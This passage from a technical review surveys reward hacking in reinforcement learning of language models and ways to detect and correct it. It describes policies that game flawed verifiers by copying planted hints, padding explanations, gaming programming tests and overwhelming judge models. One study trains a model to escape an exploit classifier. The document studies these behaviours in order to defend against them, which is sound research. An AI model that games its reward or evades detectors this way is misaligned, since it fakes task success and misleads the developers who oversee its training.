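Subtracting h without the projection suppresses exploits more strongly, but removes most of the gain in correct answers. Under plain gradient training, it has the same effect as the familiar penalty of λ on every exploit. The projected correction keeps acceptance growing at the original rate, but in this example any λ below 4 would only slow the growth of exploits, not stop it.

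Moya and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the correction drives the exploit share of accepted responses down toward a ceiling, which is lower for stronger corrections. The main assumptions are:

- Training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, and the verifier never rejects a correct answer.
- The audits cover every exploit the policy can produce during the period.
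- Enough of h remains after the projection to push against exploits, in proportion to their share.
- The verifier's reward pushes toward exploits with limited strength.

Full coverage is the hardest of these to arrange. In a simulation with audits limited to a fixed subset of the responses, exploits stayed common when the subset was small and nearly vanished when it was large. Random auditing gives every accepted response a chance of being checked, so none is permanently exempt. However, the estimates get noisier as the audit rate ρ falls, because each audited exploit counts more heavily, four times at ρ = 0.25 and a hundred times at ρ = 0.01.

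### A test with 72 audits

The researchers tested the correction on their digit-replacement task, where a small language model trained with plain GRPO had learned to satisfy the verifier without solving the problem. Each run had 20 rounds of 16 rollouts. The table shows results on test prompts, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Exploits | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
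| Before reinforcement learning | None | 30.5% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| Projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% | 98.9% |
| Projected correction | Half | 93.9% | 5.2% | 99.1% |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% | 99.5% |
| Correction without projection | All | 98.4% | 1.2% | 99.7% |
| Correction without projection | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% | 99.5% |

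Auditing every accepted response took 293 audits per run, and auditing a quarter of them took 72. The rows with partial auditing matter more, because a developer who can check every response could use the results as the reward.

The projection helped early in training but didn't improve the final result. After five rounds of full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it. In four of the five runs without it, acceptance had also fallen below its starting value, as in the two-parameter example. For a developer who cares only about the final result, a penalty on audited exploits might work as well.

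This was a favorable case. The model had only 0.5 billion parameters, the task was artificial, and the audits were never wrong. The researchers had also planted the exploit in both the prompts and the model's earlier training. Copying the hint worked on every prompt, so a few dozen audits were enough to expose it. Exploits that each work on a single prompt would be much harder to catch by sampling.

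### When and where to check

A developer can also concentrate all the checks on certain steps. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this on arithmetic problems with verifiers that wrongly accepted certain answers. In some runs, accuracy had leveled off too early, and using the exact verifier on one step in ten mostly fixed that. In others, the exploit had led the policy to unlearn the task. Using the exact verifier on one step in ten only slowed this decline, and preventing it required an exact check on every second step.

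Even then, the policy usually kept the trait that triggered the false positives and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier eventually accepted every response, so the advantages on its steps were all zero and the policy learned only from the steps that used the exact verifier.

Choosing which prompts to check can save more checks. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with no answer key, in which the reward came from a majority vote among the policy's own answers. Adding correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose at random.

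For programming tasks, Zhang's sampling before training can help a developer choose which rewarded programs to check. It flagged 77 of 250 tasks as leaky. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on those tasks failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. To find one such failure, the developer would need to check about two rewarded programs on flagged tasks, or about 48 on unflagged tasks. If the developer also audits unflagged tasks occasionally, weighting each audited exploit by one over its chance of selection keeps the estimate of h correct on average.

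### Running once to find the exploits

The closest analogue of JTT uses a whole training run to search for exploits. The developer runs reinforcement learning once, audits what the policy learned to do, and repairs the verifier or trains a detector on the exploits. A second run then starts from the original weights. Unlike JTT, this method requires audits, because successful exploits don't show up as errors.

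There is a good argument for restarting from the original model. Once correct answers fall to 1% of rollouts, most sets of 16 contain none. If the original model answered correctly 20% of the time, 97% of its sets would contain at least one. With a repaired verifier, the original model can therefore learn from nearly every prompt, while the exploiting policy gets mostly zero advantages. However, restarting discards anything useful from the first run.

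Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, built a full version of this for learned reward models. In the first stage, they trained one model to find responses that scored too highly and a small classifier to recognize them from the reward model's internal activations. The first model also earned reward for escaping the classifier, so the classifier had to keep up with new exploits. In the second stage, they trained a fresh policy from the supervised starting model and multiplied its reward by

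(classifier's confidence that the response is genuine)^γ

In one test, confidence averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, a response with a confidence of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with 0.21 keeps 4%.

The researchers also tried repairing the reward model by training it on the same exploits. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Policy | Abandons correct answers when the user disagrees | Games the programming tests | Solves new programming problems |
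|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Repaired reward model | 43.1% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Classifier scales the reward | 36.4% | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Beigi and colleagues say the classifier does better because it checks continuously, while the repaired reward model is a one-time fix that the policy can learn to get around. But the classifier isn't updated during the second stage either, so this can't fully explain its advantage.

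A classifier trained on flattery exploits detected length exploits fairly well, and vice versa, but transfer to or from programming exploits was much weaker. The method might also need changes for GRPO, because on a prompt with 4 exploits and 12 failures, exploits that keep only 4% of their reward would still get an advantage of +1.73.

Wong and colleagues used nearly the same procedure in RLVR. They trained a probe on exploits from three earlier runs and used it as a penalty in new ones. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for language-model agents, describes the same procedure with a repair in place of the penalty. During reinforcement learning, the agent learned to produce output that overwhelmed the judge model. The paper reports that adding a check on the style of the output prevented further exploitation in follow-up experiments.

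None of these experiments isolates the effect of restarting from the original weights. That would take two runs with the same repaired reward, one starting from the original weights and the other from the exploiting policy. The results support collecting exploits in a first run, but the case for returning to the original weights rests on the argument above.

### Checking the repair itself

A repair can fail without anyone noticing. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes a system that wrote new tests to block known exploits, and a judge model that assessed whether each test would work. Running the tests showed that the judge was wrong in 30 of the 61 cases where it had classified a test as blocking its exploit and execution could check that classification. Of the seven exploitable tasks it classified as repaired, only one was. A developer should therefore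 run every repaired verifier on the exploit it is meant to reject and on a solution it should accept.

A successful repair may leave other exploits open. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three leading models looked for exploits in 1,860 tasks and made 3,632 successful attempts across 409 of them, often with several different exploits for the same task. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that researchers fine-tuned on inputs known to fool it. The fine-tuning cut average false positives per training run from 655 to 42, but a new search found inputs that the repaired judges still accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

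A developer with many flaws to fix can start with the one the policy is most likely to find. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) calculated an "exposure" for each exploit before training a small model against several judges, based partly on how readily the policy already produced that exploit. In a set of 12 runs, the exploit with the highest exposure was always the first to take hold, while the exploit the judge accepted most often was first in only 6. The researchers had seeded these exploits, and in control runs without seeding, none took hold within 300 steps.

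### Leaky and hardened test suites

Repairing a verifier takes effort, and Zhang's programming experiment measured how much it helps. Zhang fixed the design and main analysis before collecting data. Two sets of five training runs used the same 250 tasks, starting model and settings. The first set rewarded programs for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the second for passing extra tests instead, about 105 per task. Zhang then scored both sets on 292 new tasks, using those tasks' extra tests.

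The original tests lowered the model's accuracy on new tasks by a measured 0.2 percentage points. The upper limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point loss being tested for. The extra tests therefore made the reward more accurate but did little to improve the model's ability.

Exploits could have become more common during training. In about 12% of the prompt groups with at least one passing program, all the passing programs failed the extra tests, so training reinforced only exploits. Zhang looked for delayed growth in 12 further runs of 800 steps with two other model families and found none. The result was convincing for one family, but noise in the other family's runs would probably have hidden a rise of four points.

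Zhang's experiment and that of Moya and colleagues both used small models and a verifier that accepted many wrong answers, but Zhang's showed almost no harm and Moya's a near-total loss of correctness. Low universality may explain Zhang's result, as Li and colleagues suggest. Even in the largest persistent source of Zhang's false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. In Moya's experiment, by contrast, copying the hint earned a reward on every prompt. Correctness checks are probably most useful when a single exploit could work on many prompts.

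The extra tests had errors too. Zhang first estimated that 69% of the false positives were actually incorrect programs, but the estimate fell to 48% as further examination found extra tests that rejected acceptable code. Researchers should therefore audit a trusted check before using it to count exploits.

### Scoring every rollout exactly

In most studies, researchers know the true reward for only some responses. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (November 2026) uses a task where a program can compute it for all of them. A set of rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. The model must explain each decision by naming the features that mattered. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out exactly which features determine each decision. The true score is highest when an explanation names all the relevant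 features and no others.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each of several flawed verifiers. The exact program also scored every rollout, but its scores did not affect the reward. The model's true score on 96 new cases was 0.731 before this training. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used for the reward | True score after training | Steps with no learning signal |
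|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Exact, but missing one rule | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Judge model | 0.865 | 26 |
| Checks only the final decision | 0.714 | 137 |
| Random error on 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
| Ignores unnecessary features | 0.692 | 75 |
| Checks that the named features are sufficient | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |

The last two verifiers don't penalize extra features, so the policy learned to pad its list. One late explanation named eight features when three decided the case. On new cases, the last verifier gave this policy a score of 0.940, but the policy's true score was 0.667. The verifier that checked only the decision also did harm, because it gave nearly every rollout the same reward. Nearly all of them had the right decision, so the policy had very little signal to learn from.

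With ten features and a 15% error rate for each, about 80% of the scores contained at least one mistake, so the harm from the random errors is less surprising than it looks.

Before training, the researchers measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations whose true scores they knew. The decision-only verifier did so 50% of the time, no better than chance, and the sufficiency verifier 21%. This test was more informative than comparing average scores. The judge model ranked only 9% of pairs wrongly and did no measurable harm, although the researchers had expected exploitation because it gave 0.884 on average at the start of training, when the true score was 0.731.

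In ten repetitions of the experiment with different software, models and settings, the sufficiency verifier always led to a lower true score than the exact verifier, by more than two standard errors in seven cases. But the gap was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment, and the researchers couldn't explain why it was smaller.

A single summary score can also hide the damage. In tests on real access rules, the padding model had the highest overall score of any version, 0.779, because it named nearly every feature and so rarely missed a relevant one. But its precision, the share of named features that were relevant, tied for the lowest.

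### A procedure for testing a fix

These experiments suggest how to test a defense against exploits:

1. **Keep a trusted check out of the reward.** Choose a set of prompts before training and score every saved version of the policy on them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this with 300 prompts per subject, every 25 training iterations. Under a weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the score from a panel of other judges leveled off. The trusted check should work differently from the verifier, because a policy can learn responses that fool similar judges too.

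2. **Repeat the run.** If an exploit takes hold in 30% of runs, three runs will all miss it 34% of the time, and ten runs will all miss it 3% of the time. The untreated baseline needs as many runs as the defense, or luck can look like protection.

3. **Count attempts as well as successes.** In Wu and Tang's runs, a developer who counted only successful exploits would have seen little wrong while the early tampering attempts were failing. Correct answers that also tamper with the tests belong in this count.

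4. **Report true accuracy beside the exploit rate.** A policy that has stopped producing working answers also has few exploits. The exploit rate should be a share of all responses, because the share of accepted responses can mislead. If acceptance rises from 40% to 80% while the exploit share of accepted responses falls from 50% to 30%, exploits have still grown from 20% to 24% of all responses.

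5. **Search for replacements.** After a fix, audit a random sample of accepted responses that no detector flagged, and track other likely biases, since correcting length made one policy more confident and less accurate. If 60 audits find no exploits, the developer can be about 95% confident that exploits make up less than 5% of those responses. A rarer exploit could still be there, and further training could make it common, so the developer needs to repeat the search on later versions of the policy.
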